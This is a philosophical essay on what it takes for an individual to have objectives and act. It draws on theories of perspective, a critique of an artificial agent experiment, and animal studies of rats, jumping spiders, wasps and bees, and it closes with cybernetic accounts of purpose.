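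Steward's condition requires a representational perspective, because perceiving and wanting are about things, and probably an evaluative one as well. Whether it also requires consciousness depends on how demanding "some form of subjectivity" is meant to be. If the phrase is meant minimally, an insect could meet the condition without us having to decide whether it feels anything.

Buehler's *Agential capacities* (2022) counts Steward among the "primitivists", who treat the capacity to act as basic. Their accounts guarantee that the individual guides the action, but he objects that they do so only by describing the capacity that way from the start. They do not explain how the capacity relates to the processes that psychologists find in the individual's perceptual and motor systems.

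He also objects to the causal theory. Its defenders often add that an intention keeps an action on course through feedback about whether what is happening matches what the agent intends. For instance, a pianist who hears her left hand playing too loudly will soften her touch. But thermostats and hormones also work by feedback, so a causal theorist has to say which feedback mechanisms amount to guidance by the person.

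Buehler's answer, at least for people and other primates, is the executive system. This is the psychologists' name for whatever controls the mind's more specialised systems. It has three main functions:

- switching from one task to another
- keeping relevant information active in memory
- inhibiting distractions and habitual responses

He supports this with visual search experiments described in his earlier paper. In one, by David Soto and colleagues, people held a red circle in memory while they looked for a green diamond. If a red circle appeared among the other shapes, it drew their attention and slowed the search. The memory affected where they looked even though they were not looking for red circles.

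Christian Olivers and Martin Eimer ran a similar experiment in which people had to remember a colour and also do a search. When they couldn't predict which task would come first, they had to keep both goals ready, and the remembered colour affected the search twice as much. Buehler interprets this as the executive system giving the memory the resources it gives to a goal. In a third experiment, by Nilli Lavie and colleagues, people who had to do calculations while searching attended to distractors more often, as one would expect if both tasks drew on the same system.

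If this is right, the same representation can be a person's objective at one moment and merely an influence on her at another. This distinction improves on the view that an objective is a representation that causes behaviour.

A commentary published with Buehler's earlier paper questions whether we understand the central executive any better than we understand guidance. Buehler can point out that psychologists have separate tests for switching, maintaining and inhibiting. But the executive system is also one of the person's parts, so he still has to explain why its control should count as hers. He answers that it draws together information and abilities from many other parts to serve tasks that face the whole individual.

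*On Action and Integration* reaches a similar position, starting from a theory that human actions come from the integrated operation of the cognitive and motor systems. The theory fits some mental actions badly. When a person does a sum in her head, for example, her motor system may contribute little. The paper proposes that the relevant kind of integration depends on the role of the executive system, which would help with such cases.

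None of this shows that every owner of an objective must have a perspective. In the experiments, the goals are representations in working memory. But Buehler also conjectures that all agents guide what they do through central structures, which need not be psychological. He mentions the suggestion that a single cell's membrane might be one. If the conjecture is right, owning an objective requires integration, which involves a representational perspective in creatures like us but need not in other agents.

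### Aiming from somewhere

Schellenberg's *Perception Involving Action* uses the example of a cat, which has to jump the right distance to land on a chair, to illustrate how a perceiver's location enters into what she perceives. The cat may not see the chair as a chair, but it sees something at a certain distance from itself that it can choose to jump onto. The example suggests a third argument about objectives. To aim at something is to place it in relation to oneself and to what one can do, so aiming requires a spatial perspective.

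Schellenberg's own argument runs from perception to action. Consider a round plate 24 centimetres across, lying on a table. From directly above, its outline is a circle. From lower down, it appears as an ellipse, which is still 24 centimetres wide but not as deep:

```
apparent depth = 24 cm × sin(angle of view above the table)
```

The apparent depth is about 21 centimetres at 60 degrees and 12 at 30 degrees. Schellenberg stresses that this appearance is a fact about the plate and the position it is viewed from, not something in the mind, and that it would hold even if nobody were there.

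A person at a table sees a plate as round even when it looks elliptical from her seat. In *Action and Self-Location in Perception*, Schellenberg (2007) argues that the person can do this because she has an implicit, practical grasp of how the plate's appearance would change if she moved. On this account, she must therefore be aware of her position as the one place from which she both perceives and acts. Schellenberg also argues that to perceive an object's own shape, someone must perceive it as something she could see from elsewhere, which presupposes that she represents where she is in relation to it.

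One objection is that a motionless being with a good imagination could work out how a plate looks from other places. Schellenberg replies that someone can have the concept of a three-dimensional object without knowing what it takes to reach for one. A perceiver has to know what reaching involves, but need never have reached for anything. This requirement is surprisingly weak, given that Schellenberg set out to show that perceiving depends on a capacity to act. It seems to allow a perceiver who has never moved and never will, as long as she has the right practical understanding.

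It is also uncertain which animals have such understanding. Schellenberg holds that it requires no concepts and no thoughts about oneself, so a cat could have it. But she does not assume that cats perceive three-dimensional objects in the full sense. Someone who agrees with Burge could add that a cat can see how far away a chair is without representing itself.

Rick Grush and Alison Springle argue that agency and perception depend on each other. They think agency depends on perception because people control their bodies by aiming at results they could perceive. In one yoga pose, it helps to tighten an inner-thigh muscle that most people cannot tighten at will. Teachers therefore tell students to press the back foot into the mat and try to drag it toward the middle. The students aim at a position of the foot, and the muscle tightens. Grush and Springle doubt that anyone can will something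 without aiming at a perceivable result. To control anything, a learner has to acquire a mapping from the result she wants to the commands that will produce it.

Grush and Springle argue that perception of space depends on agency, because sensations carry no spatial meaning until they guide movement. A sonic guide is a device that turns the positions of nearby objects into sounds for a blind person. When someone first puts one on, she experiences sounds rather than objects around her, so it isn't enough that objects in space cause the sounds. In their view, such experience gets its spatial meaning from its connection with dispositions to reach or step in particular ways.

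Christopher Peacocke had already offered a counterexample, an imagined sphere that would have spatial perception without any spatial behaviour. Light sensors cover its surface. It can't move or change shape, but it can change the acidity of its whole surface at once. Peacocke thinks it could detect a predator at a certain distance, turn acidic in response, and even keep track of its own location on an inner map.

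Grush and Springle compare the sphere to a person wearing a sonic guide among objects that give shocks. She could learn to press a button whenever the pitch reached a certain level, and we could explain everything she did without supposing that she heard anything as having a location. This comparison shows that the sphere's behaviour would not prove that it perceived space, but not that it could not perceive space. Paralysed people plainly see things as near or far, though they can't move. Grush and Springle reply that these people's brains still compute how to direct movements, even if something prevents the movements. So perception would require a brain organised for action, which is a weaker requirement than action itself.

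All this supports a limited but plausible claim about objectives. An animal that means to jump onto a chair or escape through a gap must in some way register where the chair or gap is in relation to itself. But many objectives, such as remembering a name, have no location. Grush thinks his account extends to mental actions like this, but it would have to replace spatial position with something else.

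### Hurley on having a perspective

People often act in order to perceive, as when they turn their heads to see what made a noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* calls this instrumental dependence, and contrasts it with constitutive dependence, in which acting, or being able to act, is part of what perceiving is. In *Consciousness in Action* (1998), Susan Hurley argued that perception and action each depend constitutively on the other. If she was right, having objectives requires a perspective on the world, and having such a perspective requires being able to act.

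*Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* reconstructs her argument as starting from the unity of conscious experience. Someone who sees a cake on the table and hears rain outside has both experiences within a single perspective. Adding a third state that represented the first two as belonging together would not explain this unity, because the third state would itself have to belong with them.

Hurley therefore looks to what the person can do with her experiences. If she sees the cake on the table, she can intend to eat the cake on the table, and part of what she perceives becomes part of what she intends. Hurley calls this intentional access. She thinks a perception the person could never use in this way would not be part of that person's perspective.

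People with blindsight, which is caused by damage to the visual part of the brain, seem to lack such access. Some of them are good at guessing the shape or colour of things they say they don't see, but an experimenter has to prompt them. In Hurley's view, the information is not part of their perspective because they cannot use it in their own projects.

She also requires the contents of a single perspective to be reasonably consistent. She imagines a patient with surgically separated brain hemispheres who sees a red light on one side and a green light on the other. With one hand he indicates that he sees only a red light, and with the other that he sees only a green one. We cannot make sense of both reports as expressing one perspective, so we conclude that there are two.

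Hurley argued that agency needs explaining as much as perception does. She warned against the "Myth of the Giving", the assumption that intentions come from the mind already meaningful. Her later work describes how both perception and agency could emerge from layers of control. The lowest layer is a feedback loop like a thermostat's. Further layers let a system predict the effects of its outputs, copy what it observes, hold back a response and finally try out possibilities without acting on them.

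On this view, objectives can appear gradually. Hurley discusses a chimpanzee called Sheba, who got the contents of whichever dish she did *not* point to. When the two dishes held jelly beans, she kept pointing to the fuller one, so she kept getting the smaller share. When the experimenters replaced the beans with numerals she had learned, she pointed to the smaller number and got more. Hurley interprets this as showing that Sheba could act for a reason of her own with the numerals but not with the beans. Hurley calls the settings where an animal can do this "islands of practical rationality".

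Critics have asked whether the dependence is constitutive. Brain damage might take away both conscious sight and the spontaneous use of what is seen, even if neither was part of the other. Hurley's defender says a unified perspective is unintelligible without intentional access. A reviewer of *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* suggested the more cautious claim that access is the best explanation of unity. This claim is easier to defend, but it allows that there could be perceivers who are not agents.

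Schellenberg objects instead that Hurley moves back and forth between what a person can do and what happens in the person's nervous system. Loops between sensory and motor signals in the brain do not by themselves show that perceiving and acting depend on each other. *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* replies that Hurley never makes that inference. She uses the loops to explain how a creature could come to have both capacities, and the argument from unity to show that it must have both or neither.

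Ward (2015), in *Achieving Transparency*, looks for further support in skilled action. A fluent typist is aware of typing words, and she loses her fluency if she attends to her fingers. Similarly, someone looking at a picture made of dots can attend to the dots or to the scene, but apparently not to both. Ward thinks these parallels arise because perceiving and acting are aspects of one capacity. He acknowledges a more ordinary explanation, that people are bad at attending to two things at once.

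Even if Hurley's argument succeeds, it concerns conscious perceivers with unified experience, so it doesn't show that a creature without such experience has no objectives. That conclusion would require showing that a goal can become part of an intention only through conscious perception. The argument from unity starts from conscious perception and doesn't show that intentions always need it.

### Does a standpoint give an organism objectives, or only needs?

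A starving bacterium may have no view of its situation, but theorists of autonomy such as Barandiaran would say that starving is still bad for it because it has to keep rebuilding itself. If they are right, the bacterium has an evaluative perspective without a representational one.

But an individual's needs can differ from its objectives. A man with undiagnosed anaemia may need iron without doing anything to get it, and he may go to some trouble to get cigarettes, which he doesn't need. So something can be good from an individual's standpoint without being one of that individual's objectives.

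A bacterium needs sugar and swims toward it. Theorists of autonomy regard getting sugar as the bacterium's own goal, and they could add that needing to achieve a goal to continue existing is a deeper way of having it than representing it. A robot vacuum cleaner represents the rooms it is supposed to clean, but it would be no worse off if someone wiped its memory.

This reply is persuasive about whose goal it is, but less so about what the goal is. We could equally well describe the bacterium's swimming as aiming at whatever fits its receptors, at food or at staying alive. We have ways to tell such aims apart in a person. If a woman on her way to the kitchen for coffee learns that only decaf is left, what she does next shows whether she wanted the taste or the caffeine. We can't run this test on the bacterium, because it cannot learn that a chemical lacks what it needs.

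The cell's goal also does not last long without the stimulus, whereas the squirrel can keep pursuing the nut after losing sight of the garden. The cell's receptors adapt, so a few seconds after a gradient disappears, its swimming system is in the same state as that of a cell that never encountered the gradient.

It seems best to say that the bacterium has needs, and goals that serve them, but no objectives in the squirrel's sense. An objective that can persist after the stimulus is gone, and that an individual can pursue by mistake, requires a representational perspective. An evaluative perspective may make such an objective the individual's own, although the smoker example shows that this cannot be simply a matter of survival. Conscious experience may also be necessary, but none of these arguments gives a good reason to think so.

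### An attempt to build a perspective

In *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents* (February 2026), Hongju Pae describes an artificial agent meant to have a minimal perspective. Pae takes the idea of perspective from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies how things appear in experience. A glass of water may look half full to one person and half empty to another, and an anxious person may find a whole room threatening. For Pae, this kind of perspective affects everything at once, usually goes unnoticed, influences what a person does and changes slowly.

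The agent has two internal states. A fast one responds to what it has just observed, and a slow one, called g, gradually absorbs regularities in the fast one. Both affect which action it chooses. In slightly simplified notation, the slow state changes at each step as follows:

```
g(now) = (1 − d) × g(before) + d × h(now)
```

Here h depends on the agent's recent observations and actions, and d is a fraction that sets how quickly g follows h. Training also penalized sudden changes in g.

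The agent moved around a grid with three zones, which differed only in how noisy its observations were. It received no external reward. Pae trained it to predict its next observation and to choose actions that minimized its prediction errors. After 48,000 steps, it spent almost all its time in the quietest zone.

Pae then tested whether g depended on the agent's history. The quietest and noisiest zones swapped noise levels every 40 steps. Pae reduced g's twelve components to a single number by measuring how far g lay along the line from its average under one arrangement to its average under the other. Over five training runs with different random starting points, this number typically rose gradually after a swap in one direction and fell gradually after a swap in the other. The randomness of the agent's choices also fluctuated a lot, but it depended little on the direction of the swap. Pae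 calls the pattern in g hysteresis, meaning that a state depends on its history as well as present conditions, and proposes it as a measurable sign of something like a perspective.

The result is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the design makes g respond slowly to h, much as a brick wall warms and cools with a delay. Suppose d is 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, and h jumps from 0 to 1. After ten steps g reaches 0.40, and after forty it reaches 0.87. If h drops from 1 back to 0, g falls along the mirror image of that curve.

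Pae says the two curves should differ in shape, not just in size, and describes them as asymmetric. But a simple delay would also produce a gradual rise after one swap and a gradual fall after the opposite swap. The comparison between g and the randomness of the agent's choices is also uneven, because Pae measured g along a line chosen to separate the two arrangements. That made g almost bound to move in opposite directions after opposite swaps, an advantage the measure of randomness didn't have.

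Pae attributes four features to a perspective, but the experiment tests only one of them, slow change. The other three are supposed to follow from how the agent is built. Pae acknowledges that the agent lacks full subjectivity, and leaves for future work an experiment that changes g while keeping everything else fixed.

That experiment would bear directly on objectives. After a swap, g still reflects the old arrangement for a while, which is at least a little like having an outdated view. If the agent kept returning to the formerly quiet zone while someone held g at its old value, but left when g was allowed to change, we would have some reason to say that it was looking for quiet in the wrong place, as the squirrel looks for its nut under the rose bush. This would not settle whether a noisy zone was in any way bad for the agent.

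## What do experiments show about animals acting for goals?

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food pellets may have the food as its goal. Or the pellets may only have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, so that the rat presses whenever it sees the lever and nothing in it represents the food. Watching the rat doesn't show which explanation is right, because on either one a rat that keeps getting pellets will keep pressing.

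### The outcome-devaluation test

Psychologists separate the two explanations by changing how much the rat wants the food. The test has three steps:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. The experimenter takes the lever away, lets the rat eat the food and then makes it ill, until the rat refuses that food.
3. The lever comes back, and the experimenter counts how often the rat presses it. Pressing no longer delivers anything.

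If pressing is only a response to the lever, the illness should make no difference, since nothing bad has happened at the lever. A rat that presses to get the food should press less. The experimenter has to withhold the food in the third step because otherwise the rat could learn at the lever that pressing now brings something unpleasant, and both explanations would then predict a decline.

Illness might also put a rat off pressing in general. Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), dealt with this by giving every rat two foods, sugar pellets and grain pellets. The rat earned one by pressing, and the other arrived whatever it did. For a rat that earned sugar, the design was as follows (for others, the foods swapped roles):

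| Group | Earned by pressing | Given freely | Followed by illness | Pressing in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned food devalued | Sugar | Grain | Sugar | Less |
| Free food devalued | Sugar | Grain | Grain | More |

Both groups had been ill, and both had developed a distaste for one food. To press less, a rat had to remember which food the lever had produced and combine this with its new distaste. It had learned the two things separately, and nothing before the test had connected the distaste with the lever.

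This is good evidence that the rat has an objective in the same sense as a squirrel looking for its nut. No pellet is in sight, yet the rat's pressing depends on which pellet it would bring. The rats that still like the food are even mistaken in pressing for it, because the lever no longer delivers any.

The result supports the idea that a representation of a goal can cause an animal's movement, but it doesn't show that the rat has reasons in Davidson's sense. An image of the pellet, or a memory of its taste, would explain the rat's behavior just as well as a belief with the structure of a sentence. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine later concluded that rats learn a food's new value largely by eating it again, which seems more like finding out that it tastes bad than inferring it.

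### When pressing becomes a habit

Long training can remove an animal's sensitivity to the value of a reward. In a 1982 study, Adams let some rats make 100 rewarded lever presses and others 500 before he devalued the food. When he tested them, the rats with less training pressed less than rats whose food had not been devalued, but those with more training pressed just as much. People seem to make similar slips, as when someone who has moved house drives to the old address after work, but such habits are hard to produce in experiments. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the effect of long training in human adults in 2009, but in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts to induce such habits.

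Even moderately trained rats keep pressing the lever a little after devaluation, and Dickinson suspected that this remaining pressing was habit. *Actions and Habits* (2018) therefore describes a goal-directed system and a habitual system that work in parallel and whose effects add up.

The reward schedule matters as well as the amount of training. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, point out that the devaluation experiments before 1981 all failed to find an effect. Those experiments used an interval schedule, on which food becomes available after a certain average time and the next press collects it. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of bringing food. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues matched rats on the two schedules so that a press was equally likely to bring food, and devaluation still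 affected only the rats on the ratio schedule.

Perez and Dickinson explain the difference by how the rate of food, Y, depends on the rate of pressing, B:

```
ratio schedule:     Y = n × B
interval schedule:  Y = B / (t × B + a)
```

Here n is the chance that a press pays off, t is the interval the schedule sets, and a depends on the details of the experiment. With n at 1 in 10, t at 1 minute and a at 1, values chosen only for illustration, the two schedules pay as follows:

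| Presses per minute | Pellets per minute, ratio | Pellets per minute, interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 0.98 |

A rat that doubles its pressing from 10 to 20 gets twice as much food on the ratio schedule but only about 5 per cent more on the interval schedule. Perez and Dickinson propose that rats learn what pressing produces by tracking how the rates of pressing and food delivery have recently varied together. On an interval schedule, there is little correlation to detect. The proposal can also explain the effect of long training, if a practised rat presses so steadily that its rate hardly varies any more.

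Rats with two levers that produce different foods are an exception. Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that these rats stayed sensitive to devaluation after training on interval schedules, even when only one lever was present in the test. Rats with the same amount of training on a single lever did not.

So the same movement can have food as its objective in one rat and not in another that has had more practice. The overtrained rat still goes to the lever and pushes it down, and Burge would readily count this as something the whole animal does. An opponent who thinks that only behaviour with an objective is action has to say either that the rat stops acting somewhere between the hundredth pellet and the five hundredth, or that it still has a smaller objective, such as getting the lever down. The second answer is more plausible, but the devaluation test can't support it, because the experimenters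 changed the value of the food and not of the lever's movement.

### A belief criterion and a desire criterion

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson asked when an animal's behaviour warrants an explanation in terms of belief and desire. They proposed two criteria:

- The belief criterion requires the behaviour to depend on what it causes. If pressing stopped producing food, or began to prevent it, the animal should change what it does.
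- The desire criterion requires the behaviour to depend on the current value of the result, which is what devaluation tests.

A moderately trained rat's lever pressing meets both criteria, but walking up to food can fail the first. In 1986, Wayne Hershberger reported an experiment on chicks whose food bowl moved in the same direction as they did, but twice as far. If the bowl is 1 metre away, a chick that walks half a metre toward it ends up 1.5 metres from it, because the bowl moves a metre away. A chick that backs away by 1 metre reaches the bowl, because the bowl moves 2 metres toward it. The chicks kept running after the bowl and did not learn to back away, so the sight of food seems to have drawn them forward regardless of what their running achieved.

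This kind of approach behaviour might still meet the desire criterion if that were the only test. An animal that has been ill after eating something may be less attracted by the sight of it, even if the animal knows nothing about the effects of its own movements. *Actions and Habits* therefore requires devaluation to have its effect through the link between the action and its result.

The chick's behaviour might be reasonable, since walking toward things has brought them nearer everywhere else, and a few minutes of contrary experience give it little reason to stop. Heyes and Dickinson answered a similar defence, in a later exchange with Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, by pointing to omission schedules. In these, food follows a signal, but the experimenter withholds the food whenever the animal approaches the signal. The animal gradually stops approaching because it gets nothing, but once it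 stays away and is fed, it starts approaching again. If it had approached because it believed that approaching worked, being fed for staying away should have taught it to keep staying away.

This is a strong reply to the suggestion that the animal is being rational, but it leaves open whether the animal is acting. The chick as a whole runs toward a bowl it sees and keeps chasing it when it moves. That is enough to count as primitive agency on Burge's account, and as agency on the thesis that agency begins when perception presents a target. If failing the belief criterion means that the chick isn't acting, then very few animals act, and the overtrained rat doesn't either.

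It seems better to treat the criteria as tests for one kind of explanation. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill questions the standard choice between responses governed by associations and purposive actions explained by reasons, and argues that there are at least two kinds of purposive action. If he is right, behaviour that fails the criteria could still be purposive in a different way.

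### Spiders that lose sight of their prey

In lever-pressing experiments, a rat learns over many presses what the lever does. But experimenters can use a single trial to test *Portia*, a jumping spider that takes detours to reach other spiders, on a problem that is new to it.

In *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, Tarsitano and Jackson (1997) put a hungry *Portia fimbriata*, a jumping spider less than a centimetre long, on top of a cylinder 25 centimetres high. From there it could see two dishes, each at the end of a raised walkway that started from a pole on the floor. A lure made of a dead spider on a cork disc hung over one dish, and the experimenters jiggled it until *Portia* turned toward it. *Portia* looked around for a while, fixing its large front eyes on one thing after another, and then climbed down.

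Tarsitano and Jackson tested 624 laboratory-reared spiders once each and scored the first pole each spider touched. After leaving the cylinder, a spider could not see the lure again until it was well along the correct walkway, because the rim of the dish blocked its view. In some set-ups the spider first had to walk away from the lure, and in some it had to pass the wrong pole to reach the right one.

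Tarsitano and Jackson used twelve set-ups and compared them in pairs that differed only in which dish held the lure. In five of the six comparisons, the spiders' choices clearly depended on where the lure was, and most of the spiders that chose went to the correct pole. In the sixth, too few spiders chose to show whether the lure's position mattered. Many spiders in every set-up touched neither pole, and around midday, when *Portia* is less active, only 5 of 64 touched one. Tarsitano and Jackson suggest that *Portia* may attempt a detour only when it can make out the route well enough.

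Spiders on the wrong walkway gave up far more often than those on the right one, and almost half of them did so at the top of the first pole. The lure was out of sight from the top of either pole, so the spiders could not have recognized the wrong route by the lure's absence. Tarsitano and Jackson conclude that the spiders could tell from that point which route they had taken, but don't know how.

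If the spiders were discovering a mistake, they were doing something that the bacterium swimming toward an indigestible chemical cannot do. But it may simply be that some spiders looked less carefully from the cylinder, or wanted the prey less, and so were more likely both to choose badly and to give up early. That doesn't explain very well why they so often gave up at the same place.

An animal may still smell or glimpse a hidden lure. Cross and Jackson (2016), in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, ruled out much of this with a simpler apparatus. A spider on a tower saw two boxes, only one of which held prey. The tower stood on a platform surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid, so the only dry way to either box was a roundabout walkway. All fifteen species in the study chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the wrong one. Cross, Carvell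 and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, add that the experimenters emptied both boxes as soon as the spider left the tower. Even so, 251 spiders (94 per cent) took the correct walkway and 15 took the wrong one.

The spider must therefore remember something it saw from the tower, though not necessarily the prey. Its eyes might have followed the walkway back from the prey to the pole, in which case it would only have to remember which pole to head for.

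Other experiments make that less likely. Cross and Jackson (2019), in *Portia’s capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, sometimes added a causeway that led straight to the lures. Spiders that had seen prey mostly took the causeway when there was one and the detour when there wasn't. Spiders that had seen only pieces of leaf never took the detour.

*Portia* also seems to remember what kind of prey it saw. Cross and colleagues describe an experiment in which a shutter hid the prey for 90 seconds just as the spider was ready to attack. Fewer spiders leapt when the shutter rose to reveal prey of a different species or colour. Turning the same prey to face another way made no detectable difference. In another experiment, spiders were less likely to finish a detour if the number of prey had changed from one to two, or from two to three, while the scene was out of view. A change from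 three to four or from three to six had no significant effect. The delay between the two views could be as long as 21 minutes.

Even if a spider holds back only because changed prey is strange and strange things are dangerous, it must compare what it sees with what it saw earlier, so it has kept some record of the prey. This supports the modest version of the target thesis, provided that a remembered target counts as well as a perceived one. It also counts against Frankfurt's premise that spiders have no intentions, if a plan without language can be an intention. This evidence doesn't help settle whether an amoeba, which makes no plans, acts when it feeds.

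The detour experiments also don't show whether *Portia* would meet Heyes and Dickinson's criteria. A devaluation test would require reducing the prey's value between the tower and the walkway, and the researchers didn't do this.

An experiment with water comes closer to the belief criterion. Experimenters put a *Portia* spider on an island in a tray of water, which it could leave by swimming or by leaping and then swimming. They chose at random which method would succeed. They then made waves with a small scoop, helping the spider reach the surrounding dry ground if it used that method and washing it back to the island if it used the other. *Portia* usually repeated a method that had worked and switched after one that hadn't. Two related species that don't trick their prey with signals in its web showed no evidence of solving the problem.

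This shows that *Portia* is sensitive to what its actions cause, in a situation it probably doesn't meet in nature. But a rule such as "repeat what worked, otherwise do the other thing" would produce the same choices without any representation of dry land. Cross and colleagues think a case can be made that *Portia* is what Dennett calls a Popperian creature, one that tries out solutions internally before it acts. The detour experiments support that better than the island experiment does, because on the island the spider tries out its solutions in the water.

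### The wasp that was supposed to repeat itself forever

A well-known story about a wasp seems to suggest the opposite about small brains. A female *Sphex* brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes inside again instead of pulling it straight in. She does this every time the experimenter moves the cricket, and on one occasion she did it forty times in a row.

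Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of behaviour that looks thoughtful and turns out to be mechanical. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it to its origin and collected the later attempts to repeat the experiment. The results were mixed from the beginning:

| Observer | Wasps | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Jean-Henri Fabre, 1879 | Yellow-winged *Sphex* | Forty repeats by one wasp; in another colony, wasps began to drag the cricket straight in, one of them after two or three |
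| George and Elizabeth Peckham, about 1900 | One American *Sphex* | Dragged the prey in after four, four and seven repeats on different days |
| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty repeats, then changed |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | 31 American *Sphex* | Twelve repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the loop, and nine stopped searching or did not finish |

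Cognitive scientists took the story from a 1963 book by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer. His source was apparently a 1931 survey of biology by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. The survey reports the Peckhams' contrary result later in the same paragraph, but Wooldridge left it out. Keijzer suspects that the story has lasted partly because people automatically sort what they see into agents and non-agents, and find it striking when something moves from one group to the other.

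The wasp's repeated visit to its burrow may serve a purpose. Teschner noticed that some wasps use it to turn round, so that they can come out head first and seize the prey. He also mentions parasites, which would be a reason to inspect the burrow again. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey kept it from getting stuck in the burrow. A pilot who repeats a checklist after every delay may still know what it is for, so repetition alone doesn't show that an animal isn't acting for a goal.

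But breaking the loop doesn't show that a wasp knows what the visit is for, since the tendency to go in and look may just wear off with repetition. The behaviour of Teschner's wasp number 91 is better evidence. Her caterpillar kept sliding down a steep slope before she could turn and grab it. After six failures, she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the hole and held it in place with her legs while she turned. This is a single observation, but it looks much more like a new way of reaching the same end.

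Baerends and his wife found stronger evidence in a different part of the wasp's routine. A female *Ammophila* looks after several nests at once and inspects each one, without prey, before she brings more caterpillars. The Baerendses gave wasps plaster nests whose contents they could change. The number of caterpillars a wasp brought depended on what she had found during her inspection, and the effect lasted through that day and even into the next. So something about the state of a particular nest keeps guiding the wasp for hours while the nest's contents are out of sight.

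An experiment with bumblebees also distinguished repeating a movement from reaching a goal. Olli Loukola and colleagues reported in 2017 that the bees could learn to move a small ball to a marked spot for sugar water. Some bees watched a trained bee move the farthest of three balls, the only one that wasn't glued down. When these observers were alone with three loose balls, they usually moved the nearest. They evidently hadn't just copied the movements they saw, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would have stopped moving the ball if they no longer wanted the sugar water.

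If the *Sphex* story had been true of every wasp, it would have counted against wasps being agents on an account where agency begins with flexible control, but not against Burge's or Barandiaran's accounts, which already count single cells as agents.

### Tomasello's four kinds of agency

Tomasello's account does start with flexible control. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), he describes four kinds of agency in the line that led to human beings, and uses living animals as models of the extinct ones. What separates the kinds is how an animal controls its behaviour, more than how clever the behaviour looks:

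| Kind of agency | Model | Control structure |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Lizards | A feedback loop compares what the animal perceives with its goal, and the animal acts or holds back |
| Intentional | Squirrels and other mammals | An executive level runs through possible actions before the animal acts, chooses among them and inhibits the rest |
| Rational | Great apes | A reflective level monitors the executive level's decisions, with some grasp of causes and of others' intentions |
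| Socially normative | Humans | Partners and groups form shared goals and hold themselves to shared standards |

He places creatures such as the nematode worm *C. elegans* below the lizard. The worm moves about and feeds, but in his view it does not act as an agent, because stimuli drive its behavior. A lizard hunting insects has a goal, looks for situations relevant to it and can decide not to strike.

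Brockmann's wasps are a problem for this starting point because it depends on flexibility, which comes in degrees. Ten of them broke the loop and twelve did not, but it would be absurd to count only those ten as agents. Tomasello can reasonably answer that flexibility belongs to the way an animal controls its behaviour in general, and that one rigid routine proves little. But then researchers would have to examine a whole range of an animal's behaviour before they could say whether it is an agent. This answer also weakens the case for excluding the worm, because the worm's behaviour changes with hunger and experience too.

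The devaluation test doesn't sort animals into Tomasello's kinds of agent either. A rat that passes can update the value of its goal, but a single feedback loop that stored that value might pass too. Choosing between routes before setting out is closer to what the executive level is supposed to do, and the spider *Portia* does this with a brain that would fit on a pinhead. Tomasello is reconstructing human ancestry, so he could accept that spiders evolved a similar organisation independently.

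But *Portia* may plan differently from a squirrel. It looks slowly and methodically before committing to a route. Tarsitano and Jackson found no simple rule that predicted its choices, and thought the next step was to study how it scans. If the spider compares routes by tracing them with its eyes, then it does by looking some of what a squirrel does in imagination. It would still have to remember the result, but it might not need a second level of control to get it.

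## Is goal-directedness a fact about a system or a way of describing it?

Tomasello's simplest agents, such as lizards, compare what they perceive with a goal and act on the difference. A thermostat does much the same when it compares the temperature of a room with its setting and turns on the boiler. If this process gives the lizard a goal, it seems to give the thermostat one too. Some theorists accept that the thermostat has a goal, while others think a goal requires more than feedback. A third group thinks whether a thing has a goal depends partly on who is describing it and why.

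### Purpose as feedback

The comparison between animals and self-correcting machines comes in large part from research done during the Second World War. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleague Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that narrows the gap between an actual state and an intended one.

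Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. They deny that this makes every machine purposeful. A clock and a gun both have uses, but the clock's hands do not move toward a final position, and someone can fire the gun at random. They count a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful because reaching a goal is part of how it works.

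The torpedo relies on negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls the next correction. Suppose a missile is 8 degrees off course, and each correction removes a fixed multiple k of whatever error is left:

```
new error = (1 − k) × old error
```

If k is 0.5, the error shrinks from 8 degrees to 4, then 2, then 1. If k is 2.5, each correction overshoots, and the error goes from 8 degrees to 12 on the other side, then back to 18, then to 27. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw a similar pattern in people with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison with machines therefore led to a hypothesis about the patient's brain as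 well as a new description of his behavior.

It is less clear whether they considered purpose a fact. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they also call the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact. When someone decides to drink, they argue, she selects the act of drinking, and her muscles carry it out without separate commands. Yet when they define behaviour controlled by feedback, they again describe the goal as the final state that someone interprets as the purpose.

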